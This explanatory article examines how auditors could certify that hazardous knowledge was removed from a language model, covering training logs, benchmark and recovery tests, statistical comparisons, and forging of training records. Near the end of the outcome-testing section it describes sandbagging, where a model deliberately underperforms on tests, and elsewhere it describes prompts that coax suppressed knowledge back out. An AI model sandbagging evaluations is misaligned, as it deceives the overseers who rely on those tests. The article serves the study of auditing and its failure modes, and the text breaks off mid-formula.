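# Certifying the removal of knowledge from an AI model: auditing the process or testing the result

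## What can a certificate of knowledge removal vouch for?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on hundreds of billions of words, and it learns facts about nearly everything those words cover. Some of these facts worry developers and governments, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. Developers therefore try "knowledge removal", which here means either keeping such knowledge out of the training text or taking it out of a model that already has it.

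Anyone who relies on the removal needs a reason to believe the developer, because nobody can simply open the model and check. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model does not hold facts the way a database holds rows. An outside auditor can work instead from records of how the developer made the model and from tests of the finished model. Here, a process certificate is an auditor's statement that documented steps took place, and an outcome certificate is an auditor's statement that the finished model failed to show the knowledge under stated tests.

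### Weights, steps and checkpoints

The finished model consists of its weights, billions of numbers that together determine which word comes next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the training program takes a mini-batch, a small sample of the training text, and measures how badly the current weights predict it. This measure is the loss. The program then computes, for every weight, how a small change would affect the loss (the gradient), averages the gradients over the mini-batch and moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

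w′ = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the rule for updating a model's weights during training. Each step averages the gradients of the passages in a mini-batch, multiplies the average by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the current weights. Only the average reaches the weights, so a single passage leaves no separate mark that anyone could later find and delete. Different passages can also have nearly the same average, which makes data forging possible, where a developer presents other data that would have produced the same updates.

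Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, originally to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. Each copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is a segment. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a training transcript as the checkpoints, the data in the order of use, the code, the settings and the random seeds. It calls the developer the prover and the auditor the verifier. A verifier with a transcript can re-run a segment and compare the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

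Files can change later, so auditors also need hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. A developer who publishes a dataset's hash before training has made a commitment to its contents. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties a commitment needs: it reveals nothing about the content (hiding), and the developer cannot later substitute different content (binding). A commitment fixes what a file contained on a given day, but it is not evidence that the training program read the file. A developer can just as easily commit to a false log.

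To give these terms a scale, suppose a developer has trained a model with 7 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of filtered text. These figures are close to those in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports training several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Each step used 4,194,304 tokens (2,048 passages of 2,048 tokens), and a full run took 131,130 steps, or about five days on 128 high-end processors. Suppose the hypothetical developer's run had the same step size and number of steps, and that the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints. Each segment then spans about 131 steps and 550 million tokens, and the saved weights fill about 14 terabytes at two bytes per weight. After training, the developer put the model through 300 steps of unlearning, and it now announces that the model has no hazardous knowledge of virology.

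### Two routes to removal

The hypothetical developer has used both known methods of removing knowledge. One is filtered pretraining, which means training a model from scratch on data that excludes documents on a topic. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for entries on a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dual-use biology. The strictest version of their filter removed every document with two or more matches, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier (a model that sorts documents into classes) reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them. An auditor of such a training run would expect to see the term list, the classifier with its cut-off, and hashes of the remaining documents.

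An unlearning run further trains an existing model. The developer assembles a forget set, which is the data or topic to remove, and usually a second set of harmless text on which the model should keep working. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods. The most direct one reverses the sign in the formula above, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Another, RMU, pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random directions while holding its activations on harmless text in place. Unlearning produces less paperwork than filtering: a starting checkpoint, an ending checkpoint, the two datasets and a log of the steps. It also takes less work, since three hundred steps are about 0.2 per cent of the 131,130 that pretraining took. A developer can decide to run them after the model is finished.

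### What each certificate claims

An outcome certificate for the invented model might mainly report that the auditor put 868 four-option questions on dual-use biology to the weights being certified, and that the score did not differ measurably from the 25 per cent expected from guessing. It could also report other tests, including recovery tests, in which the auditor tries to bring the knowledge back by further training. Each finding is statistical and holds only for the questions, prompts and amount of effort used. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models each inspection of an unlearned model as a hypothesis test that can give the wrong result. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, at a cost of c each, and weighs the total cost, mc, against the chance of missing a developer who has not complied.

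In a process certificate, by contrast, the auditor states that the developer started from certain initial weights, trained on the data behind a certain hash in a certain order, and then carried out 300 unlearning steps with certain settings. The auditor makes no claim about what the model knows. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) classifies such material as "process-bound evidence" and notes that it fits best when the developer has planned for verification from the beginning. That seems right in practice, since a developer who discarded its checkpoints cannot produce them when an auditor asks two years later.

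Both kinds of certificate concern what is in the model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when a prompt supplied it. A model certified as lacking certain knowledge could therefore still be useful to someone who supplies that knowledge.

### Four links from a record to an absence

According to Thudi and colleagues, any claim of unlearning requires both a procedure with the properties that ensure removal and auditable evidence from the model's owner that they carried it out correctly. For hazardous knowledge, it helps to split these requirements further, because the evidence can fail in separate ways. An auditor can conclude from a training record that the knowledge is absent only if four things are true.

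1. The record is faithful: every documented step took place as described.
2. The record is complete: it leaves out no step that affected the weights.
3. The procedure is effective: a developer who carries it out as described does remove the knowledge.
4. The weights are the same: the model under certification, and in use, is the one the record ends in.

Any of these can fail while the other three hold. Faithfulness fails, for example, if the invented developer's log lists 300 unlearning steps but the engineers stopped after 30, when the model's general performance began to slip, and made up the other 270 entries. The log still omits nothing that touched the weights, the full 300 steps would have worked, and the released weights are the last ones in the log. Choi and colleagues call the general case, in which the prover claims more training than took place, data subtraction.

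They call the opposite trick data addition, and it breaks completeness. Suppose the developer carried out every documented step but also trained, between those steps, on extra mini-batches of virology papers that the filter had rejected. The record would be accurate but incomplete. Such omissions need not be malicious. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk) and the start-up Mithril Security, point out that competition and the experimental nature of the work give developers reasons to under-report how many unplanned changes went into a working product.

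Removal can be ineffective even when everyone is honest. The invented developer could perform all 300 steps, log them correctly and release the resulting weights, and the old answers could still come back when somebody stresses the right keywords in a prompt. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports this kind of recovery for existing methods, and finds that those that resist it tend to severely damage the model's other abilities. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, suggests that the sign-reversing method trains the model to treat the forget text as a trigger for ignorant-looking output, while leaving the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues, reviewing earlier safeguards of this family, write that several hundred steps of further training or fewer could undo them, which is about as many steps as the developer's whole unlearning run.

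The last link, between the certified model and the one customers use, is perhaps the easiest to forget. Even if the record is faithful and complete, the procedure works and the auditor signs, the company could still serve customers the version from before the unlearning run because it answers medical questions better. Aguirre and Millet describe a case in which an auditor correctly certifies one model, but a malicious provider deploys another and users can't tell. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can compare hashes. Customers who only send questions to the developer's servers can't do this because they see only the answers. Substitution can also happen at any earlier handover, such as between the filtered dataset and the training run, so Balan and colleagues require proof that the inputs to each stage are the outputs of the one before. As of 2025 they knew of no system that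 did this from raw data to a user's answer.

An auditor who is 95 per cent sure of each link, given that the earlier ones hold, should be about 81 per cent sure of all four (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If a link is broken, the record no longer supplies a reason to think the knowledge is gone, though it may be gone anyway; the engineers who stopped after 30 steps may have been lucky. An outcome certificate does not need the first three links. It assumes instead that the tests would have found the knowledge if it had been there. It still needs the fourth link, because the auditor has to have tested the weights that people use.

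### The influence of data and the capability of a model

"Unlearning" refers to two aims that people often confuse, and a record may show whether one has been met but not the other.

The older aim is to remove the influence of particular data. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased, and researchers began to ask what this should mean for a model that had already trained on the data. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives the usual definition of unlearning as removing the influence of specific training samples, ideally so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. Some copyright complaints also concern particular data. The newer aim is to remove a capability. For example, nobody should be able to get help with a pathogen out of the weights, whichever documents that help came from.

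An accurate and complete record is nearly enough on its own to show that the influence of data has been removed. If a patient's file was in no mini-batch, it cannot have changed the weights. Bogen and colleagues make this point about a web domain that a developer leaves out of training. The third link then holds almost by definition, because leaving the file out is the removal.

For a capability, the same record does not establish the third link. Bogen and colleagues give examples. A model may produce a phone number even if its developer deleted every document containing it, because the model has learned from many other phone numbers. The image generator CommonCanvas had no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training data, but it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's own photographs of him. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains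 enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and few developers would want a model without high-school chemistry. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the analogous problem for single facts. After an unlearning run removes the target fact, the model can still infer it from related facts that it kept.

Protecting copyright and removing hazardous knowledge can call for different procedures. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on one article from *The Washington Post* and one from *The New York Times*, where the developer has the rights to only one. The developer could remove everything the unlicensed article contains, or only what it added beyond the licensed one. *Forgetting-MarI* argues for the second option, which is sensible for copyright but would fail for hazardous knowledge. If two papers describe the same laboratory method, each adds very little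 to the other, so removing one paper's marginal effect leaves the method in the model.

Even the strictest standard for unlearning has the same difficulty. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the forget set. But someone has to choose the forget set, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a convenient one can omit records that contributed. If the invented developer's forget set holds only half of the relevant virology papers in the training data, its model could meet the standard and still answer from the other half.

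Conversely, a model may pass every test of removal even though the removed data helped shape its weights. Suppose some of a hospital's case reports got past the developer's filter and later went into the forget set, and the hospital had never agreed to their use. After the 300 steps, the model may fail every virology question anyone tries, but the reports still shaped the weights from which those steps began. Thudi and colleagues say that when a method adjusts a trained model, the data still had a part in the decisions that led to the final model. Bogen and colleagues suggest that suppressing the model's outputs might not be a relevant remedy if the hospital's complaint is about consent. The developer's record, if it is faithful and complete, is the hospital's best evidence that the developer used the reports.

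## What does testing the finished model show, and what can it miss?

An auditor can test the finished weights without the developer's log or checkpoints. But how much a pass shows depends on the test. A model can fail to answer a plain question but answer a reworded version, or fail to answer both until it gets a little further training.

### Multiple-choice questions

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is an exam. The standard one comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public exam on how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the questions cover precursors to the dangerous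 knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses.

The auditor gives the model questions with four options, A to D, and counts the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. Li and colleagues ran this test on Zephyr-7B, an open model about the size of the invented developer's, before and after applying their unlearning method, CUT. Its biology score fell from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, while its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0.

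They read a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. They had some support for reading low scores this way, because both models they tested scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish, before unlearning and after it. That is decent evidence that the unlearning affected more than the models' answers to the public questions, although the same project produced both sets in the same format.

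Suppose the invented developer's model scores 27.5 per cent on the 868 biology questions. Pure guessing on that many questions would, 95 times in 100, give a score between about 22 and 28 per cent, so the auditor cannot distinguish the model's score from guessing. But a model that knew 30 answers and guessed the rest would average 27.6 per cent. Those 30 answers could be trivia or the steps of one laboratory method. The auditor has to look at which questions the model got right, preferably after asking each one several times with the options shuffled.

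### Rewording and coverage

Auditors also reword the questions or add text before them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tried several such additions on unlearned models and scored each written answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the reference answer it reproduced in order. A Llama 2 model scored 0.973 before other researchers trained it to forget Harry Potter and 0.568 afterward. With an added instruction to play an absolutely obedient agent, the unlearned model scored 0.779, though this test used only 35 questions. The same instruction raised the score of a Llama 3 model that had been trained to answer "I don't know" about 30 famous people from 0.456 to 0.805, slightly above the 0.794 it scored before unlearning.

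No single addition works on every model. When Chen and colleagues used the sign-reversing method on the same 30 people, the obedience instruction lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.157. They raised it to 0.538 with a technique that needs access to the weights. They blurred the person's name with random noise, measured how the model's internal activations changed, and added that change back in while the model answered. So an auditor has to try many additions and take the highest score, but the highest of many scores on a few dozen questions will be somewhat high by luck alone. Running the same additions on a model that certainly lacks the knowledge would show how much of that score is due to luck.

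Rewording questions only helps with facts that the test already covers. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts the questions in MUSE, a popular unlearning benchmark, cover. They used an extraction model to turn the benchmark's news articles and books into lists of facts, each made up of two things and the relation between them (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). MUSE's 100 questions covered 0.8 per cent of the facts in the news articles and 7.1 per cent of those in the books. The researchers then removed every fact that also appeared in the text the model was allowed to keep, and had a language model write roughly four questions for each remaining fact. For the news articles, this gave 69,609 questions on 16,912 facts.

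Unlearning looked less effective on the larger set. For one method, the number of answers that the model reproduced fell by 45 per cent on MUSE's news questions (from 33 to 18) but by only 21 per cent on the new ones (from 4,688 to 3,702). However, the new questions contain errors. When Jiang and colleagues checked samples by hand, only 76 per cent of the facts from the news and 61 per cent of those from the books were accurate, and the reference answers fitted the source text in 91 per cent of cases for the news and 84 per cent for the books. If a reference answer is wrong, a model's correct answer is marked as wrong, so some of the new questions probably miss knowledge that the model still has.

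An auditor of hazardous knowledge should also skip the step in which Jiang and colleagues remove facts that appear in the permitted text as well. That step cut the number of reproduced answers by 71 to 73 per cent. Their paper describes the overlap as making unlearning look more effective, but in its figures the overlap raised the amount that the models seemed to remember. Jiang and colleagues treat the removed answers as false alarms, since a model is allowed to keep what its permitted text also teaches. That suits a copyright complaint, but an audit of virology knowledge should count a hazardous method wherever the model learned it.

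### Recovery tests

A model's weights may still hold knowledge that no prompt brings out, and an auditor can look for it with a recovery test. The auditor chooses questions that the model answered before unlearning but no longer answers, fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on other material, and asks the questions again at intervals. The model passes if its score stays low.

Fine-tuning can show that a model kept the removed knowledge only if the fine-tuning material does not contain the answers, because a model that never knew them could learn them from the material. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) therefore requires that the material give no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, meet this condition by using facts that nobody can guess from one another. They fine-tune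 the model on some of the removed facts and ask about the rest, so correct answers must come from what was already in the weights. With the unlearning methods they tested, fine-tuning recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning.

A weaker recovery is harder to interpret. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on two of five removed topics, a model correctly answered 9 of 60 questions on the other three (15 per cent, with a margin of error from about 8 to 26 per cent). Some of the nine may be lucky guesses that any model would make once fine-tuning had adapted it to the style of the questions. To find out, the auditor would have to apply the same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on the topics and see whether it also answers nine correctly.

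The result also depends on the training settings. In its recovery experiments, *Unlearning That Lasts* chose the number of steps and the learning rate to recover as much knowledge as possible, regardless of the effect on the model's other abilities. Auditors should probably do the same, because someone who wants one piece of hazardous information may not mind ruining the model to get it. A pass means that training on this material with these settings recovered no more knowledge than the score shows. A badly chosen learning rate can let almost any model pass, so it is worth trying several.

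### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

All these tests need a standard for ignorance, and the natural one is a second model that the developer trains in the same way but without the data. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) turns the comparison between the two models into a statistical test. Ribero presented it for Google Research in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (June 2026), as a test for auditors who can only query a model and analyse its outputs.

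The auditor collects outputs from both models and asks whether they could come from the same distribution. This takes a measure of distance between the two sets of outputs. The auditor computes the distance, then shuffles the outputs between the sets many times and computes it again after each shuffle. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ. One of the distances allows for a tolerance, ε. If P(S) and Q(S) are the probabilities that the first and the second model produce an output in some set S, the distance is

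max over all S of [ P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) ]

With ε = 0, this is zero only if the two models behave identically. With ε = 0.1, it is zero as long as the first model is no more than about 10.5 per cent more likely than the second to produce any given set of outputs. The auditor then repeats the check with the models swapped.

Ribero and colleagues tried the test on an image classifier, which is much simpler than a language model. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and applied four unlearning methods to make it forget ten images. They also retrained it from scratch without the ten images, once with half as many steps and once with a different batch size, so these two models are clean by definition. The table gives the share of repetitions in which each test flagged a failure.

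| Treatment | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining, half as many steps | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Retraining, different batch size | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The two-sample test flagged a clean model every time, only because that model had trained for fewer steps, and it flagged two of the unlearning methods only one time in ten. With ε = 0 it flagged everything. To fix this, the researchers propose a three-sample test, which checks whether the unlearned model is closer to the original model or to the retrained one. It cleared both clean models but only one of the unlearning methods, random labels.

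Ribero and colleagues warn that they used simplistic versions of the methods, so the table is not a ranking. For hazardous knowledge, "closer to the clean model" is a lenient standard. A model passes if it has moved slightly more than halfway from the original to the clean one, and the half of the knowledge that remains may still be dangerous. An auditor may also find no difference only because they collected too few outputs. Accordingly, *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, which tried its own statistical test on images and Shakespeare's text, presents the test as a tool for falsifying claims of unlearning.

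### When nobody has trained the clean model

The clean model usually does not exist, because developers turn to unlearning to avoid paying for a second training run. Even if they trained a second model, it might not be clean. If the developer's filter let some virology papers through, a model retrained on the same filtered text would also learn from them, and comparing the two models would not reveal the problem.

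Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, set up an experiment in which the clean model exists, to test how well an auditor could work without it. They made up facts about things that do not exist, so no model could know them in advance. They taught small open models, of up to 1.7 billion weights, four facts to forget later and four to keep. For each model, they also trained a clean reference on the same sequence of text without the four facts to forget. Nine models and five random seeds made 45 cases, from which they produced 820 unlearned models.

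A common test compares the unlearned model with a clean reference model on the phrasings that appeared in training. In one study, models that did well on this test still showed knowledge of the facts when the wording changed. On new paraphrases, their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts that a model has never learned. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right words, so this difference means roughly 17 times the probability. An unlearned model can therefore match the clean one on the auditor's questions and differ greatly from it on another set.

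Yang and Yeung then tried fixed pass marks, which need no reference, and tested the clean reference models against them. Only 1 in 45 passed. One mark required better recall of the four kept facts than most of the models had achieved even before any unlearning. An auditor without a clean model to test could not have noticed this and would have blamed the unlearning methods.

A more modest test worked better. The auditor invents similar facts that no model was trained on and checks whether the unlearned model has a lower loss on the forgotten facts than on the invented ones, after adjusting for how hard each fact was for the model before it learned anything. This test failed the models with their knowledge intact in all 45 cases and passed the clean models in 44. Passing still proved little, because only 28 per cent of the unlearned models that passed were as close to the never-learned level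 as one retraining typically is to another.

Such a test cannot fail any model if it uses too few facts. With four forgotten facts and four new ones, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight have the lowest losses. Even the strongest possible result, in which the four forgotten facts have the lowest losses, would therefore occur by chance 1 time in 70. Yang and Yeung judged up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and to avoid false alarms across all 20 they needed a chance below 1 in 400. With four new facts, the test could not fail any model, however much it had retained, and it failed none of the 820. With 16 new facts, there are 4,845 possible choices, and the test failed 498 models. An auditor who reports a pass should therefore also report whether the test could have produced a fail.

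All this works only because the facts are arbitrary. Yang and Yeung prove, under assumptions that they call strong, that an auditor without a reference can reliably pick out the properly unlearned model only if the available observations determine how well a clean model would do. Other made-up facts show how well it would do on arbitrary facts, but not on facts that a model can work out from what it was allowed to keep. In TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors, a model can partly guess one author's details from the style of the others. The clean model had a loss of 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten authors, against about 8 on unrelated new questions, and every unlearned model failed when judged by the standard of the new questions.

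Virology seems closer to TOFU than to made-up facts, because a model trained on ordinary biology will get some WMDP questions right even if it was never trained on a hazardous paper. Nobody can say how many without training such a model. Even a clean model may score too high to meet the 25 per cent mark on the invented developer's certificate.

### Failures from any cause, and underperformance

Outcome tests do not depend on the developer's account, so they can catch failures from any cause. If the auditor asks about information that remains in the model, the answer reveals the failure, whether the engineers stopped the unlearning run too early, chose too small a forget set or made a mistake nobody anticipated.

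An auditor has to ask about a fact to find out whether the model still knows it. Jiang and colleagues could list the facts in a fixed set of articles and books and write questions about each one. No such list exists for hazardous virology. An auditor can make one from the forget set, but it will again miss anything the developer failed to include in that set.

A model can also perform worse on a test than it is capable of. Often this is innocent, because developers train models to refuse hazardous questions. Li and colleagues point out that an unlearned model might still hold the knowledge and refuse to answer. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is more worrying. A developer could train a model to answer badly whenever a question looks like part of a test. A capable model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it, if it can recognise tests and something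 in its training rewarded low scores on them. Either model could pass a test for removal and then help a customer who asks in an ordinary way.

A score well below 25 per cent on four-option questions suggests that the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), because reliably avoiding the right answer requires some information about which one it is. But a model that sandbags more carefully would score 25 per cent. Fine-tuning is a better check. The auditor trains the model to answer harmless exam questions correctly. If its score on the hazardous questions then jumps within a few training steps, the knowledge had not been removed.

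With access to the weights, the auditor can also examine the model's activations. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the right answers from the activations of their unlearned models, using half of the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. It did only slightly better than guessing on the other half. They concluded that CUT, their unlearning method, had not merely hidden the knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong, since the knowledge could be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

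Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, instead compare the weights before and after unlearning. For every weight, they measure how strongly the model's loss on hazardous text responds to a small change in that weight. Of the 12 unlearning methods they studied, three changed this measure by less than 0.1 per cent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, while RMU changed it by about 7 per cent. If a model's exam score had fallen sharply but this measure had barely changed, an auditor would have good reason to suspect that the knowledge was still in place. They caution that a large change does not prove removal. The comparison also requires the original weights, which an auditor normally has to get from the developer.

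Yang and Yeung found that a dishonest provider could leave the knowledge in the model and still pass all of their output-based tests in 12 of 45 cases. Their argument about what certification cannot do covers auditors who can only query the model, so it does not settle what an auditor could establish with access to the weights or to a known training pipeline.

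## Can the final weights reveal which data produced them?

Thudi and colleagues argue that an auditor who has the final weights and every checkpoint cannot use them to prove that a particular document was absent from the training data, because a developer could have reached the same weights with different data.

### Two mini-batches, one update

Each training step subtracts the learning rate times the mini-batch's average gradient from the weights. For example, a toy model might learn from numbers by adjusting a single weight, w, which is always its prediction. If its loss on a number x is (w − x)²/2, the gradient is w − x. The average gradient is then w − 3 for both the mini-batch {2, 4} and the mini-batch {1, 5}. If w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, either mini-batch moves it to 0.3. An auditor who knows the learning rate and sees the weight before and after the step can work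 out that the numbers averaged 3, but cannot tell whether 4 was one of them.

Suppose the developer used {2, 4} and somebody demands that the developer remove the 4. The developer can leave the weight at 0.3 and replace {2, 4} with {1, 5} in the log. An auditor who re-runs the step with {1, 5} gets 0.3, which matches the log exactly.

Thudi and colleagues define data forging as producing a training log that keeps every checkpoint of the real run but replaces the mini-batches with others from a dataset that lacks the unwanted data. Each step, when re-run, must produce weights within a small distance ε of the next checkpoint. The definition allows some error because re-running even a genuine log rarely reproduces the checkpoints exactly on real hardware.

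### Why the weights cannot define unlearning

Many researchers had defined a model as having unlearned a document if its weights are the same as, or close to, weights that training without the document could have produced. The toy model meets this definition for the 4 before the developer does anything, since training on {1, 5} also gives 0.3. The same model then counts both as having learned from the 4 and as having unlearned it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the final weights cannot show whether a developer has unlearned anything.

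A developer might instead retrain without the document and offer the log of the new run as proof. The auditor would check it by re-running steps, as in a scheme called proof-of-learning. But proof-of-learning was designed to catch someone who steals a model and claims to have trained it. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent the whole log, whereas a developer faking unlearning already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the entries for steps that used the document. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that a sequence of checkpoints also cannot prove that a document was left out of training.

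This is why they ask for evidence about the procedure. In their view, unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. They compare it to differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any one person. Differential privacy is also a property of the procedure that produces the statistics. Similarly, nobody can tell from a winning lottery number whether the draw was fair.

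### Large mini-batches and the theory of forging

The toy case works because its numbers are convenient, so Thudi and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose two datasets come from the same source. The average update from a large mini-batch will usually be close to the average for the whole source, whichever dataset the mini-batch comes from. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example, and b is the number of examples in a mini-batch, then

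P(the mini-batch's update is at least ε from the average) ≤ σ² / (b × ε²)

Two mini-batches each within ε of the average are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other at a tolerance of 2ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, at most 10 per cent of mini-batches of 1,000 examples are more than ε from the average, and at most 1 per cent of mini-batches of 10,000.

From this they prove that for any ε above zero, almost every dataset is part of some larger dataset that can be forged using a completely separate dataset. The proof assumes the developer can choose the size of the mini-batches and draw unlimited new data. It also concerns the larger dataset, so it does not show that anyone can forge the particular log an auditor holds.

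The bound is also weak at the tolerances an auditor might use. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.000001, it guarantees nothing unless a mini-batch has more than a trillion examples, while the invented developer's entire run used about 270 million passages. Forging may still be possible with far smaller mini-batches, but showing that would take an experiment.

Thudi and colleagues ran one on LeNet-5, a small network they trained to recognise handwritten digits. To replace each mini-batch that had used a particular image, they formed many random mini-batches from other training images and kept the one whose update came closest to the real next checkpoint. With 1,000 images per mini-batch, the error was around 10⁻⁶. Larger mini-batches gave much smaller errors, as the theory predicts. Even when they could draw on only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

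They describe these results as initial and do not settle how small an error must be before a verifier should accept it. They also warn that their forgeries may not pass every scheme for checking logs.

### How exact a forgery has to be

Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small depends on the error of an honest log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both errors.

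Honestly kept logs have errors because computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). On graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation in training, the order often depends on short speed tests run beforehand, so it may change from one run to the next.

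Suliman and colleagues trained four small models, one on census records, one on film reviews and two on images, and recomputed the training steps ten times. They then forged mini-batches with the method of Thudi and colleagues and with a later one that replaces each unwanted example with a close neighbour of the same class. The two methods performed about equally well. The results depended heavily on how much they had to replace and on the number format, since formats with fewer digits round more coarsely. The table gives the honest error for the digit classifier and the typical size of forging errors relative to honest ones across the models tested.

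| Number format | Honest error, digit classifier | Forged error, whole mini-batch replaced | Forged error, one example replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | about 10⁻⁸ | at least 10,000 times larger | 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| float16 | up to 9 × 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times larger | 10 to nearly 100,000 times larger |
| bfloat16 | up to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | about 100 times larger | similar, or 10 times larger |

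A verifier who knows the honest error would therefore catch nearly all of these forgeries. The exceptions were some bfloat16 forgeries that replaced a single example and were about as accurate as an honest log. This matters because developers of large language models commonly train in bfloat16. The replaced example was one of 100 in its mini-batch. The invented developer's mini-batches have 2,048 passages, so replacing one should affect the average even less.

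Whether one example can be replaced also depends on what the model has already learned. If the model predicts an example well, its gradient is small and many other examples can replace it, but an example it predicts poorly has a large gradient and is hard to replace. A developer who used the example several times has to forge each of those steps, including early ones where the model predicts it poorly. This suggests that a document containing information new to the model would be harder to hide than one repeating what it had already learned, though Suliman and colleagues did not test this on hazardous text.

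### Choosing the tolerance

The verifier has to choose ε, and the right value depends on the hardware. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier re-runs steps on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, sees errors of about 10⁻⁸ and sets ε to that value. If the developer honestly trained the model on a Tesla V100, an older data-centre GPU, the error can be as large as 10⁻⁶, and the verifier rejects a true log. Raising ε to avoid this makes logs easier to forge.

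According to Suliman and colleagues, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023) is stricter and allows no error at all, because a computer that repeats the same operations in the same order must get the same result. Suliman and colleagues did get zero error when they turned off the speed tests and used the original GPU and software, but the error came back with a different GPU. An auditor who allows no error therefore needs access to the same hardware and software, and would otherwise reject honest developers.

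Baluta and colleagues also give conditions that an auditor can check at a particular checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of examples from the data they consider could have produced that step exactly. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. This limits the earlier result, because a given log may not be forgeable even though some are. However, a proof that rules out exact matches is little help to a verifier who has to accept approximate ones.

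All of these measurements come from small models. The largest that Suliman and colleagues used had 5.7 million weights, while the invented developer's model has 7 billion, about 1,200 times as many. The ratios in the table may not hold at that scale, so an auditor would have to measure the honest error again for the model in question.

### Exact matches

An exact forgery would pass any tolerance that an honest log passes, because its only error would be the same rounding error. Exact forgery is easy in the toy model because the model has only one weight. Suppose it has a second weight, v, with a loss of (v − x²)²/2. The average gradient for v is v − 10 on {2, 4} and v − 13 on {1, 5}, so the auditor can tell them apart. {2, 4} is the only pair of numbers that gives both updates. Forgery becomes possible again with three numbers in a mini-batch. For example, {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} have the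 same sum and the same sum of squares, so they move both weights by the same amount.

Every weight adds a condition that the forged mini-batch has to meet, and every extra example gives the forger more numbers to adjust. Suliman and colleagues work this out for fully connected networks, a simple design in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. With one example per mini-batch, they prove that no two different examples can give the same gradient. With b examples of d numbers each, and d₁ units in the first hidden layer, they prove that infinitely many exact forgeries exist if

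d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

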